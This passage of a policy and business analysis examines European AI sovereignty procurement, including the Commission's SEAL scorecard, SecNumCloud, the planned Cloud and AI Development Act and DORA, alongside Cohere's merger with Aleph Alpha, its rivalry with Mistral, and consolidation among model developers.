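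South Korea probably has the strongest group of other candidates. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage, to develop national foundation models. SK Telecom has since released a model with 519 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Command A+. A larger model isn't necessarily better, but these companies can clearly train models on a similar scale, and some have large parent companies to pay for it.

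The state-funded Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has released its open-weight Falcon models since 2023. AI21 Labs in Israel has sold its Jamba models to businesses, including for private deployment. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model with open training data and code. Customers can examine how Apertus was built in far more detail than they can with Large 4 or Command A+, but it is probably too weak for demanding agent work. Google DeepMind, based in London, is far ahead of all of them, but an American company owns it.

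None of these developers seems to compete regularly for European government contracts. The Korean developers have concentrated on their home market, and Apertus has no large sales force behind it. Chinese open-weight models are a bigger threat to both Cohere and Mistral, because they score higher and customers can download them without going through a salesperson.

### Where Cohere and Mistral meet

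There seems to be no public tender in which both companies are known to have bid, but Baden-Württemberg's civil service assistant, F13, used models from both Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

Mistral and Cohere both have fairly well protected home markets. The French defence ministry already has an agreement with Mistral, so a military buyer who wanted Cohere's software would have to explain why that agreement wasn't enough. A Canadian department could buy from Mistral, but its own government owns shares in Cohere and gains if they rise. Both governments can therefore discourage the foreign supplier from bidding without banning it.

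Germany is the largest market where Cohere and Mistral can compete on fairly equal terms. Cohere gets Aleph Alpha's staff and contacts. Mistral would benefit if the planned EU cloud law favours European-owned suppliers, although its many American investors could complicate that. The federal government has encouraged both companies, but neither its letter of intent with Mistral nor its plan to become a key customer of the merged Cohere is close to producing an order.

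German companies have also divided their support between Cohere and Mistral. Schwarz Group finances Cohere and hosts its products on STACKIT, while Deutsche Telekom has invested in Mistral and plans to sell Mistral's models to businesses and public institutions. A city that already buys cloud services from Schwarz Group or Deutsche Telekom will probably hear only about the developer its provider backs. SAP has worked with both Mistral and Aleph Alpha, as well as OpenAI.

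Banks and manufacturers are freer to choose. Cohere works with Royal Bank of Canada and Mistral with HSBC, and a bank in Frankfurt could test both companies' products on its own documents. But the two may compete less directly than they appear to, because Cohere also plans to run its software on Mistral's infrastructure. Part of what the Frankfurt bank pays for Cohere's assistant could then go to Mistral.

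## How governments decide whether a supplier is sovereign

Cohere plans to have a headquarters in Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg, but managers in Toronto run the company and Canadian courts can give it orders. A German ministry that wants to buy European AI therefore needs a rule for deciding whether Cohere qualifies. European governments have written several, with different results. Germany's C5 scheme sets no condition on the owner's nationality, while France's SecNumCloud would exclude Cohere. Under the European Commission's method, the result may depend on whether Cohere signs the contract or only supplies software to a German company that signs it.

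### The Commission's scorecard

In October 2025 the European Commission invited cloud companies to bid for work for the EU's own institutions, and used the tender to test a way of measuring sovereignty. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) divides sovereignty into eight objectives, from ownership to environmental sustainability. Evaluators use the bidders' answers, supporting documents and public information to produce two results.

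One measure is an assurance level from 0 to 4, called SEAL. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies, but a company from outside the EU has exclusive control. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, though important foreign dependencies remain. SEAL-3 allows outsiders only marginal control, and SEAL-4 requires complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies. Evaluators set a level for each objective, and the lowest becomes the overall level, so a bidder can't make up for a weak legal position with excellent security.

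The other result is a score out of 100, which ranks the bids that reach the required level:

sovereignty score = sum of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight, over all eight objectives

The supply chain has the largest weight, at 20 percent. Legal sovereignty has 10 percent, which seems low given how much European buyers worry about foreign courts. The Commission says the tender already had other safeguards for legal matters and security.

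In April 2026, the European Commission awarded contracts worth €180 million in total to four providers, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Bidders had to reach at least SEAL-2. Three winners reached SEAL-3, including STACKIT, Schwarz Group's cloud company, according to the Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). The fourth, a group led by the Belgian telephone company Proximus, reached SEAL-2 with Google technology that European companies operate. The group's partners include Mistral.

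None of the winners reached SEAL-4. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* acknowledges that this level isn't realistic at present because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. It also says that checking bidders' self-declarations took a lot of work.

Cohere plans to offer its sovereign products on STACKIT, so STACKIT's SEAL-3 result is good news for Cohere. But STACKIT earned that result for its own cloud services. Adding Cohere's software could change it because, under the guidance, evaluators should also examine subcontractors and suppliers.

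### An example with invented marks

Suppose a ministry uses the framework to buy an AI assistant. Cohere offers its Command A+ model on STACKIT. A competitor offers an assistant on a cloud much like Amazon's, with an American owner, separate German companies and staff who live in the EU. The weights below are the Commission's, but the marks are illustrative, and a real evaluator might disagree with them.

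| Objective | Weight, % | Cohere on STACKIT, out of 10 | US-owned cloud, out of 10 | Cohere's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (ownership, finance, jobs) | 15 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Legal | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Data and AI | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Operations | 15 | 7 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Supply chain | 20 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Technology | 15 | 7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Security and compliance | 10 | 8 | 9 | −1.0 |
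| Environment | 5 | 7 | 8 | −0.5 |
| Total score | 100 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 15.0 |

Cohere gets a middling strategic mark because STACKIT is German but Cohere's management is in Toronto. Its legal mark is also middling, since it must obey Canadian courts and does a lot of business in the United States. It does well on technology because anyone may inspect and modify Command A+. Both bids rely on American chips, so both do badly on supply chain. The American company is slightly ahead on data-centre efficiency and security certificates, which a large company can afford more easily.

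Strategic and technological sovereignty account for 9 of the 15 points in Cohere's lead. The supply chain has the largest weight but adds only 2 points, because the bids score almost the same on it. Cohere would still lead by 12.5 points if all eight objectives counted equally.

The weight given to price could easily decide the contract, though. Suppose the sovereignty score makes up 20 percent of the final mark and price 40 percent, with the cheaper bid getting all 40 marks for price and the other proportionally fewer. Cohere's 15-point lead on sovereignty is then worth 3 marks. If the bids are otherwise equal and Cohere charges 10 percent more than its competitor, it loses 3.6 marks on price and so loses the contract. To win, it can charge at most about 8 percent more, but respondents to McKinsey's survey expected sovereign products to cost 10 to 30 percent more.

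The minimum level matters even more than price, because bids that fall below it are excluded. At SEAL-2, Cohere would probably qualify. The American-owned cloud would be borderline, depending on whether the evaluator thought its German companies were separate enough from their parent. At SEAL-3, both bids would probably fail, because the guidance describes this level as complete insulation from non-EU law and, for the AI objective, "EU design AI". Command A+ comes from a Canadian company, so adding it to a SEAL-3 cloud could lower the bid to SEAL-2.

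Cohere might avoid this by letting STACKIT bid, acting only as a software supplier with no access to the system, and replacing Command A+ with Aleph Alpha's Kolibri, which was developed in Germany. If Kolibri earned one more mark for data and AI, the score would rise by only one point, but the bid might also move up to SEAL-3, which would remove many competitors. Kolibri may therefore be more useful to Cohere in public tenders than one would expect from its benchmark results.

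### Germany's C5 and France's SecNumCloud

C5 is a catalogue of security criteria from the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. An independent auditor checks whether a cloud service meets them and writes a report for customers. The provider has to disclose where it processes data and which country's law applies, but foreign ownership doesn't disqualify it, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have C5 reports. German law requires a report for many cloud services that handle patients' data, so a hospital may have to ask Cohere's cloud provider for one, but it won't help the hospital choose between a Canadian and an American supplier.

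France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, added an ownership test to SecNumCloud in 2022. The provider must have its registered office and main establishment in the EU. No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24 percent of the capital or votes, and non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39 percent.

Cohere fails the location condition because it is based in Canada. Moving to Berlin wouldn't be enough, since Europeans would also have to own at least 61 percent of the company. Aleph Alpha's former owners and Schwarz Group together probably own little more than a tenth. Mistral would easily meet the location condition if it wanted the certificate for its own cloud, but it would have to add up the shares of Samsung and its American investors to check that it meets the ownership condition.

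SecNumCloud is much less strict about foreign technology. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, obtained the certificate in December 2025 for a cloud built on Google's software. Cohere could similarly supply its software to a certified French cloud company that operates it without Cohere's help. It would then compete with Mistral, whose models the French company Numspot already plans to offer in this way.

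### The planned EU law

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill proposed on 3 June, would create four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy anywhere in the EU. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) says the bill targets a shortage of data centres and dependence on a few foreign cloud companies. The bill still needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) was last updated.

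The expected shares in the table come from three separate analyses, but they add up to 100 percent. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) gives the level 1 share, William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* gives the level 2 share, and ICLE, an American think tank, gives the share for the top two levels.

| Level | Main conditions | Share of public-sector use | Could Cohere provide the service itself? |
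|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | established in the EU, data kept in the EU, self-assessment | about 70% | yes, through a German company |
| 2 | independent audit, rules on staff and on training AI with data | about 20% | probably, with separate European operations |
| 3 | no control from outside the EU, staff generally EU citizens | about 10% with level 4 | only if the Commission recognises Canada |
| 4 | as level 3, plus control over critical software | included in level 3 | no |

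Mondaq's *Cloud computing, AI and EU cloud control* gives the conditions for the lower levels, and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* gives those for the upper levels. Only levels 3 and 4 fit Stan's description of the law as defining sovereignty by EU ownership and control. Cohere wouldn't need to count as European for about 90 percent of public-sector use.

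But level 2 wouldn't exclude Cohere's American competitors either. Open Future, a European think tank, complains that it would still admit "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving American hyperscalers. Cohere would have a legal advantage over Amazon only at level 3, and would lose it if the Commission didn't recognise Canada.

A German subsidiary wouldn't solve the problem at level 3, because the bill's definition of control covers influence through intermediate companies. The test also applies to relevant subcontractors, so Cohere might not avoid it by working for STACKIT. It's unclear whether a company that only licenses software would count as a subcontractor. From level 2 upwards, auditors would see a full list of direct and indirect shareholders, according to ComplexDiscovery. They might learn details of the Canadian government's stake in Cohere that haven't been disclosed to Canadian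 taxpayers.

Member states would have a year after the law takes effect to decide which public services need level 2 or higher. An authority that then had to change its cloud would get at most 12 months, but McKinsey found that such moves typically take three to four years. Authorities will probably make frequent use of the bill's exceptions, which apply if no suitable service exists, a recent tender attracted no suitable bids or the cost would be disproportionate.

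The levels apply to cloud services, so a ministry that runs Cohere's model on its own machines would probably avoid the ownership question. A weaker preference would still apply to tenders for innovative AI systems. Buyers would have to award points for contributions to European AI, and the Commission suggests at most 15 of 120 points (12.5 percent). These points must not decide who wins. Cohere would presumably earn some of them for Aleph Alpha's research in Heidelberg.

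### Would Canada qualify?

The Commission could let companies from a foreign country apply for level 3 if that country met six conditions. Canada has a good chance of meeting the one on data protection, because the EU has accepted its privacy rules as adequate since 2001. However, that decision covers only commercial organisations under Canada's federal privacy law, and the Commission would have to check that the decision applied to the service being offered.

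The country must also keep its cloud market open to EU companies and give them equivalent access to public contracts. Canada has signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and has a trade agreement with the EU, which should help, but its policy of buying Canadian where possible may count against it.

The condition on sanctions is a more serious obstacle. The country must not be able to make a cloud company disrupt its service or enforce sanctions that aren't legitimate under EU or national law. Canada's own sanctions legislation binds Canadian companies abroad. Canada usually coordinates with the EU, but the two don't always sanction the same people. A strict reading of the condition could exclude any country with an independent sanctions policy, though the Commission might read it more loosely for a close ally.

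Another condition limits foreign governments' access to non-personal data. In 2022, Canada began negotiating a US CLOUD Act agreement that could allow American investigators to send orders directly to Canadian companies. If Canada concludes it, the Commission will find it harder to treat the country as a safe alternative to the United States.

Even if the Commission recognised Canada, Cohere would still have to prove that its owners couldn't give Canada access to customers' data or interrupt the service. The Commission would have to suspend or withdraw recognition if Canada stopped meeting the conditions. A ministry that had bought a level-3 service could therefore see its supplier lose its qualification, even if the software hadn't changed. Open Future wants a public consultation and a published assessment before the Commission recognises any country. It also wants an independent board to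 coordinate the system, because it thinks the Commission is exposed to geopolitical pressure.

### What banks have to check

A bank in the EU doesn't have to choose a European supplier, but its regulators expect it to plan for losing its current one. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank must investigate a technology supplier before signing a contract, keep a register of its contracts and consider whether it depends too heavily on one company. The contract must state where the supplier processes data and, for important functions, let the bank and its supervisors inspect the supplier.

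DORA also requires an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. The bank has to describe how it would move the work to another supplier or do it itself without interrupting its business, and test the plan. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, has similar expectations for critical suppliers. A system that approves loans is probably critical, but an assistant that looks up mortgage rules may not be if advisers can find the rules themselves.

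An exit plan for Cohere's North, for example, would have to include replacing the search model and reprocessing the bank's documents. If the bank has 10 million passages of 500 tokens each, a machine that processes 50,000 tokens a second would need about 28 hours to get through all 5 billion tokens. Testing the new search and rebuilding employees' automated workflows could take months.

The bank also has to check that a replacement supplier doesn't depend on the same infrastructure as the current one. Mistral is an obvious alternative to Cohere, but Cohere plans to run its software partly on Mistral's machines. A failure at Mistral could then take away both the service and the backup.

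The planned EU law could add to these duties. Banks and other private companies in critical sectors could assess their cloud services in the same way as public authorities, and the Commission could later make this compulsory. The Commission expects regulated companies to copy governments' requirements even if it does not require them to. That would increase demand for sovereign suppliers, though perhaps slowly, since companies rarely change supplier for sovereignty alone.

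### Contracts and promises

Governments have announced a lot of support for Cohere, but very little of it is an order for software:

| Commitment | Value | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's computing subsidy, announced December 2024 | up to C$240 million | public funding |
| Canada's memorandum with Cohere, August 2025 | none | statement of intent |
| Canada–Germany Digital Alliance, December 2025 | none | political cooperation |
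| Canada–Germany AI declaration and Sovereign Technology Alliance, February 2026 | none | political cooperation |
| Germany as anchor customer, reported April 2026 | none | reported intention |
| The Commission's contracts with STACKIT and three others, April 2026 | €180 million in total | signed, for cloud services |
| Canada's shares in Cohere, October 2026 | up to C$1.6 billion | investment, paid in stages |

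In the August 2025 memorandum, Canada and Cohere agreed to look for ways to use the company's AI in the public service. The memorandum didn't commit any department to buy anything, and no large federal software order with a published value seems to have followed. The government has put far more money into Cohere as a funder and investor than it is known to have spent as a customer.

The two agreements between Canada and Germany are about cooperation between governments, not purchases. They may have helped Cohere by introducing it to German officials and making the merger easier to defend. The only signed contracts in the table that pay for a service are the Commission's, for STACKIT's cloud rather than Cohere's models.

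Even if the German government wants to be Cohere's anchor customer, Cohere would normally have to win its contracts against other bidders. EU rules generally require federal ministries to open service contracts above about €140,000 to competition. The exceptions are mainly for defence and security, and an ordinary AI office assistant would be hard to fit into them.

A German federal contract could add roughly 9 percent to Cohere's annual recurring revenue. Baden-Württemberg's government put the price of the most common commercial assistant at about €26 a month per workstation. If Germany bought Cohere's assistant for 100,000 federal officials at that price, it would pay €31 million a year, or about $37 million. The contract would also be a useful reference for selling to other governments, provided the officials used the assistant.

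Governments are making industrial policy with little information about how much civil servants use Cohere's and Aleph Alpha's products or how well the products work. Baden-Württemberg did not publish the number of active users of F13, its civil service assistant. No public audit seems to have measured whether civil servants work faster with either company's products than with American ones.

### Should governments prefer domestic or allied suppliers?

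Security is the usual argument for preferring suppliers of a particular nationality, but it is a better argument for strict requirements on the service. The Commission's bill lists espionage, sabotage, sanctions and monopoly pricing among the risks of relying on foreign cloud companies, and the American order that cut off two Anthropic models in June shows how customers could lose access. Yet an air-gapped copy of an American open-weight model may be safer than a Canadian model in someone else's cloud.

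A government can gain bargaining power from an alternative product without buying much of it. The commercial assistant would cost Baden-Württemberg €1.34 million a month. If the state could get a 10 percent discount by threatening to use F13 instead, it would save €1.6 million a year, more than it spent on developing F13 in 2025. The threat works only if officials would accept the alternative. The alternative can also be open-source software, so bargaining power isn't necessarily an argument for Cohere.

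Supporters also hope that suppliers will learn from demanding public customers. A company that has adapted its software to German files and procedures can sell the result to the next authority. F13 benefited the government more than the supplier. Baden-Württemberg learned to run its own assistant, but Aleph Alpha lost the customer and didn't win the neighbouring states.

The costs are easier to calculate. McKinsey's premium of 10 to 30 percent would add €1.6 million to €4.8 million a year to the state's bill for an assistant as expensive as the one in Baden-Württemberg's comparison. Officials might also get a weaker tool. ICLE argues that complete insulation from foreign control isn't realistically available for the cloud and AI services that matter most. The Commission can reply that all four winners of its tender offered high technical quality, but that tender was for cloud services, where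 European companies are much closer to the Americans than they are in frontier AI.

Trade rules limit how far governments can restrict procurement. The WTO's procurement agreement allows restrictions that are necessary to protect public order, and the Commission has based its bill on that exception, so authorities must show a connection to public order before they can require the higher levels. Open Future wants to remove this condition or define it broadly so that more services could get stronger protection. That would make the law more useful to European suppliers but harder to defend in a trade dispute.

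The American technology industry already objects to the narrower version. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) presents the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. These companies have an obvious commercial interest, but the complaint has some basis, because a Canadian company could qualify for level 3 while an American one with identical technology could not. *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (Euronews, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament want the law both to give Europe more control and to help its technology industry grow. The public-order defence weakens as they put more emphasis on industry.

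A preference can also replace dependence on Microsoft with dependence on Cohere. If officials know that their ministers want Cohere to succeed, they may hesitate to reject a poor bid or change supplier later, and Cohere would have less reason to keep its prices low. The Commission reduced this risk in its own tender by dividing the work among four providers. Its bill would only require governments to consider using several suppliers, whereas Open Future wants them to use several by default.

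Strict conditions that several companies can meet are therefore easier to justify than promises to one company. A German ministry could require SEAL-2, give Cohere and Mistral smaller contracts for the same work, and have officials test both assistants on ministry files. It would pay more at first and have to support two systems, but it could then give the larger order to the supplier of the better assistant, and neither supplier could assume it would keep the ministry's business.

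## Consolidation among second-tier model developers

A ministry can divide its work between Cohere and Mistral only while both keep training models. Several similar developers have stopped since 2024. Patience had predicted "a thinning of the herd" in 2026 as small developers struggled with computing costs, and he saw the Aleph Alpha deal as an example.

One merger can't confirm that prediction, because almost any theory about the industry can explain a single deal after the fact. A list of comparable companies is more useful, provided it includes some that stayed independent.

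### Nine developers since 2024

The companies in the table all trained general models and sold them, or services built on them. AMD announced the price of its Silo AI purchase, and the other 2024 prices come from press reports.

| Company | Date | Buyer or investor | Price or new money | Did it keep training general models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft (licence and hiring) | about $650 million | no, turned to business software |
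| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon (licence and hiring) | about $330 million | no known new ones |
| Silo AI | July 2024 | AMD (purchase) | $665 million | small ones, inside AMD |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google (licence and hiring) | about $2.7 billion | no, adapted other developers' models |
| AI21 Labs | May 2026 | Nebius (partnership) | reportedly tens of millions of dollars | unclear, stopped selling them separately |
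| Reka | June 2026 | Moonvalley (merger) | not known | yes, for robots and other machines |
| Aleph Alpha | September 2026 | Cohere (purchase) | 10% of the shares, about $2 billion on paper | yes |
| Mistral | September 2026 | Samsung and others (investment) | €3 billion | yes |
| Cohere | October 2026 | Schwarz Group, Canada and others (investment) | up to $5 billion | yes |

Seven of the nine companies in the table gave up their independence or their old business. Only two of those seven combined with another model developer, and most of the others ended up with a larger technology company. Consolidation in the sense of rivals merging is still fairly rare here. Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha is the only case in the table of one seller of language models buying another. Nine companies are too few to calculate a rate, however, and developers that quietly stop training don't appear in any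 list of deals.

In the United States in 2024, Microsoft paid to license Inflection's models and hired its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff, instead of buying the company. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. The licence fees helped to pay back the start-ups' investors, and the remaining employees had to find a new line of business.

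Such a deal is quicker than a purchase and may escape a merger review, though not reliably. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for the deal to reduce competition much. Companies still use the method. In May 2026, the cloud company Nebius agreed to license software from the AI company Clarifai and hire its founder and core team, according to Paul, Weiss' *Nebius to License AI Technology, Welcome Core Team From Clarifai* (2026).

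#### AI21 and Reka

AI21 last completed a funding round in November 2023, according to Calcalist's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round*. The company had seemed safe in 2025 because the press incorrectly reported that it had raised $300 million from investors including Google and Nvidia. Nvidia held advanced talks to buy AI21 at a valuation of $2 billion to $3 billion, but they failed, according to Calcalist's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through*. Nebius's later talks to buy the company also failed.

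In May 2026 AI21 cut its staff from about 180 to 70 and stopped selling its models as standalone products. It kept Maestro, software that chooses the best combination of models and tools for an AI agent. The company had concluded that selling models alone didn't bring in sustainable revenue (Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*).

AI21 and Nebius officially have a commercial partnership, but Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* describes it as close to an "acquihire", a purchase of a company mainly for its staff, for tens of millions of dollars. Investors had valued AI21 at $1.4 billion in 2023. According to Gilad (2026), in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*, AI21 had changed its business focus four times by November 2026, and its two remaining founders were promoting a new product with Nvidia's support.

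Reka was in a better position, having raised $110 million at a $1 billion valuation in July 2025 with backing from Nvidia and Snowflake (SiliconANGLE, *Multimodal AI startup Reka AI raises $110M at $1B valuation*, 2025). Eleven months later it merged with Moonvalley, which develops video models. The merger brought in two former Google DeepMind researchers who had contributed to the models behind Veo, Google's video generator (Reka, 2026). Reka now describes its field as AI for the physical world, so it competes less with Cohere in office assistants than it used to.

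#### What large companies pay for

Large companies have also bought more specialised developers. Nvidia acquired Kumo AI, a small company that makes foundation models for business data (Goldman, 2026, *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition*).

Decart, an Israeli start-up, develops interactive video models and software that makes AI chips work faster. Nvidia invested in it at a $4 billion valuation, and by August 2026 Decart was considering a $5 billion sale (Globes, *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit*, 2026). Anthropic planned to buy it for $6 billion but withdrew after examining the company (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic cancels $6B acquisition of Israeli AI start-up Decart*). In November, Amazon bought the chip software for $7.5 billion to make its Trainium chips more competitive (i24NEWS, *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion*, 2026).

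Amazon therefore paid at least 75 times as much for that software as Nebius is reportedly paying AI21. The two deals aren't alike, but the price gap suggests that large companies value cheaper computing far more than another language model.

### Cohere and Mistral as buyers

Cohere and Mistral have mostly bought small teams that build products. Excluding Aleph Alpha, they made eight such purchases in 2026:

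| Buyer | Company | Date in 2026 | What it adds | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Reliant AI | by October | AI for drug research and healthcare | not known |
| Cohere | AISLE | agreed October, closed November | finding and repairing software flaws | undisclosed |
| Cohere | cubic | November | checking program code | undisclosed |
| Mistral | Koyeb | February | running applications in the cloud | not known |
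| Mistral | Emmi AI | May | simulating physical systems for industry | undisclosed |
| Mistral | Pimento | September | designers and developers for its chatbot | €3.8 million or €12.7 million |
| Mistral | New Material | October | designing tools with customers | undisclosed |
| Mistral | SkipLabs | November | checking code written by AI agents | undisclosed |

AISLE is the most important of Cohere's three acquisitions. *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* reports that AISLE has offices in San Francisco and Prague, and that Cohere presented the purchase partly as an investment in Europe (Deschamps, 2026). AISLE's 50 employees will form the core of a new security business with its global centre in Prague. One founder will run that business, another will be responsible for Cohere's own security, and a third, Stanislav Fort, will join the teams that train Cohere's models (Cohere).

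cubic's team will help Cohere's engineers find flaws in their own code and will set up a unit for secure programming. Reliant AI, which has offices in Montréal and Berlin, gives Cohere specialists in an industry where companies guard their research data closely.

#### A product team or a model developer

A buyer can usually add a product team without giving up anything it already has. Cohere had no large security business, so AISLE's software didn't replace an existing product. Cohere signed a letter of intent in mid-October and closed the purchase about four weeks later.

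Aleph Alpha's products overlap with Cohere's, and Aleph Alpha's customers have built their work around them. Patience asks whether PhariaAI will become the layer that runs Cohere's products or whether one platform will absorb the other. If Cohere keeps both, it must pay to update and support two platforms, but if it drops PhariaAI, it may lose the German customers it paid to acquire.

The duplicate model, Kolibri, may be worth keeping because it could qualify for European tenders that exclude Command A+. Few product teams bring that kind of legal advantage, and few come with a separately owned research company or two governments that expect jobs.

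The merger has also taken much longer. On 13 November Cohere counted Aleph Alpha among its completed deals, but *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (Nichols, 2026), published the same day, described the merger as still in its final stages. The article put Cohere's workforce at just over 800, while Cohere expected more than 1,000 employees with Aleph Alpha. Both details make it less likely that the merger had closed by then, almost seven months after its announcement.

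#### Mistral's purchases

Mistral has bought no rival developer of language models. It bought SkipLabs, whose six engineers will build checks that let coding agents find and correct their own mistakes, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages* (2026). It also bought Pimento, which made advertising images for more than 180 brands, mainly to have Pimento's staff improve Vibe, the chatbot formerly called Le Chat. Even the higher of the two prices reported for Pimento in Dina (2026), *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*, equals 0.4 percent of the €3 billion Mistral had just raised.

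Acquiring Emmi AI, an Austrian company founded in 2024, gives Mistral more technology of its own. Emmi builds models that speed up engineering work, and Mistral wants to sell them to aircraft and car manufacturers (Tech.eu's *Mistral acquires Austria’s Emmi AI* (2026)).

A language model can summarise a contract, but a legal department also needs to find the clause behind an answer, compare two drafts and have someone approve the change. FrenchWeb's *Avec New Material, MISTRAL veut maîtriser le passage du modèle au produit* (2026) explains that the New Material team will build such tools with customers and report common needs to Mistral's developers, who can then write a feature once instead of rewriting it for each customer.

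### Four explanations

People in the industry give several reasons for these deals, and each one predicts something different:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Only large companies can afford training | much richer buyers, and sellers that stop training |
| The seller was in trouble | failed fundraising, job cuts and a price below the last valuation |
| The buyer needs local presence and political standing | a foreign buyer that keeps local offices and managers |
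| The buyer needs a complete product | small purchases of things the buyer lacks |

#### Training costs

The cost of training probably does not fully explain the American deals of 2024, in which three of the world's richest companies hired start-ups' researchers and the start-ups stopped trying to train leading models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion only nine months before its deal, so it could have paid for more training. It probably doubted that enough customers would pay for the result. AI21 also attributed its own retreat to revenue rather than the cost of training.

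More capital helps a developer that can't afford to train a model customers want, but it doesn't help much if customers can get a similar model free. Suppose a developer with 100 customers spends $30 million a year on its own model. To recover that cost, it must charge each customer an average of $300,000 a year more than it would for the same software built on a free model, and convince them that its model is worth the difference.

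High training costs are also a poor explanation for the Aleph Alpha merger, because adding a small company's revenue barely lowers those costs as a share of total revenue. If a new model cost $200 million, that would be 50 percent of Cohere's annual recurring revenue, or 45 percent with Aleph Alpha's revenue included. Cohere would save more by training one family of models instead of two, but Aleph Alpha released Kolibri after signing the agreement, and Cohere has announced no plan to stop Aleph Alpha's model training.

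Still, the merger helped Cohere raise money. When the companies announced the deal, Schwarz Group promised its €500 million, about seven times what Aleph Alpha had in the bank at the end of 2025. Schwarz might have invested in Cohere anyway, but as a part-owner of Aleph Alpha, it had an obvious reason to back the company acquiring it.

#### Distress

AI21 closely fits the second explanation. It failed to complete a funding round, lost two possible buyers and then dismissed most of its staff. Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs* (2026) reported in April that the company was looking for an exit because its language models had not succeeded in the market.

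Character.AI doesn't fit the pattern, because Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in its deal with the company, which investors had valued at $1 billion the year before. Decart's price rose after Anthropic withdrew from talks, which is a reason not to read too much into failed negotiations.

Aleph Alpha was making losses, had missed its sales target and planned to cut jobs. But it had enough cash for more than two years, and on paper its owners may have received four times the company's earlier valuation. They were probably selling before the company got into serious trouble, which can be wise because a developer's position can worsen quickly. AI21 went from talks at more than $2 billion to mass layoffs within months.

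#### Local presence

The third explanation fits Cohere best. Cohere is a foreign buyer that will keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office, give two Aleph Alpha managers senior jobs and open a headquarters in Berlin. It also gains relationships with German companies, as Constellation Research lists SAP, Infineon, Bosch and Deutsche Bank among Aleph Alpha's customers. Reliant AI, AISLE and cubic also have European offices.

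AI21 was looking for a buyer in the same month that Cohere announced the Aleph Alpha deal. It also had language models designed for businesses, and it was in enough trouble that Cohere might have bought it cheaply, but there seems to be no evidence that Cohere tried. If Cohere had just wanted a weak competitor with usable models, AI21 would have been an obvious candidate, so Germany was probably a large part of Aleph Alpha's appeal.

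A presence in Germany doesn't require such a large purchase. Mistral opened an office in Munich and hired about 30 people. To justify giving up 10 percent of the company, Cohere has to gain more than a presence, such as government contacts and a reputation as partly German. Until a federal ministry signs a contract, nobody can say whether those gains were worth $2 billion in shares.

The explanation also doesn't apply to the rest of the industry. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were American companies hiring from American start-ups. AMD may have wanted Silo AI's European customers and engineers, but it doesn't seem to have needed political support. Patience wonders whether demand for sovereign AI will outlast the present geopolitical tensions. If it doesn't, this reason for buying local companies will disappear.

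#### A complete product

The small purchases in the second table fit the fourth explanation well. Mistral had models but needed help running applications, designing tools and checking code. Cohere wanted to sell security and healthcare products without spending years developing them.

Aleph Alpha and AI21 both shifted their focus to the software around their models without acquiring other companies. Patience thinks Aleph Alpha's software makes Cohere's product more complete, but Cohere already had North, so it didn't need to buy a company with more than 250 employees for that.

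Cohere's interest in Germany therefore best explains why it chose Aleph Alpha, and Aleph Alpha's weak results explain why its owners accepted a small share of the merged company. Training costs were an indirect factor, since both companies would have needed less outside help if models were cheaper to train.

### Reasons to doubt a wave of mergers

Investors are still putting a lot of money into independent developers. If Cohere reaches its target, it and Mistral will have raised about $8.5 billion within two months. That is more than the roughly $6.4 billion buyers paid, in cash or shares, in the six exits with a known or reported price. But most of the new money went to two companies, which would also happen if investors were abandoning the rest.

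New developers also keep appearing. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2025, raised $2 billion that July. Reflection AI, started by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised the same amount in October 2025 to build open-weight models. Jonas Andrulis, who left Aleph Alpha, is reportedly founding another AI company (Patience). Both funding rounds depended heavily on famous founders, so they are weak evidence of an ordinary start-up's chances.

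The cost of reaching a given level of capability is also falling. Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri on 768 chips. If it rented them for three months at €3 an hour each (the real figures aren't public), the bill would be:

768 chips × 2,160 hours × €3 = about €5 million

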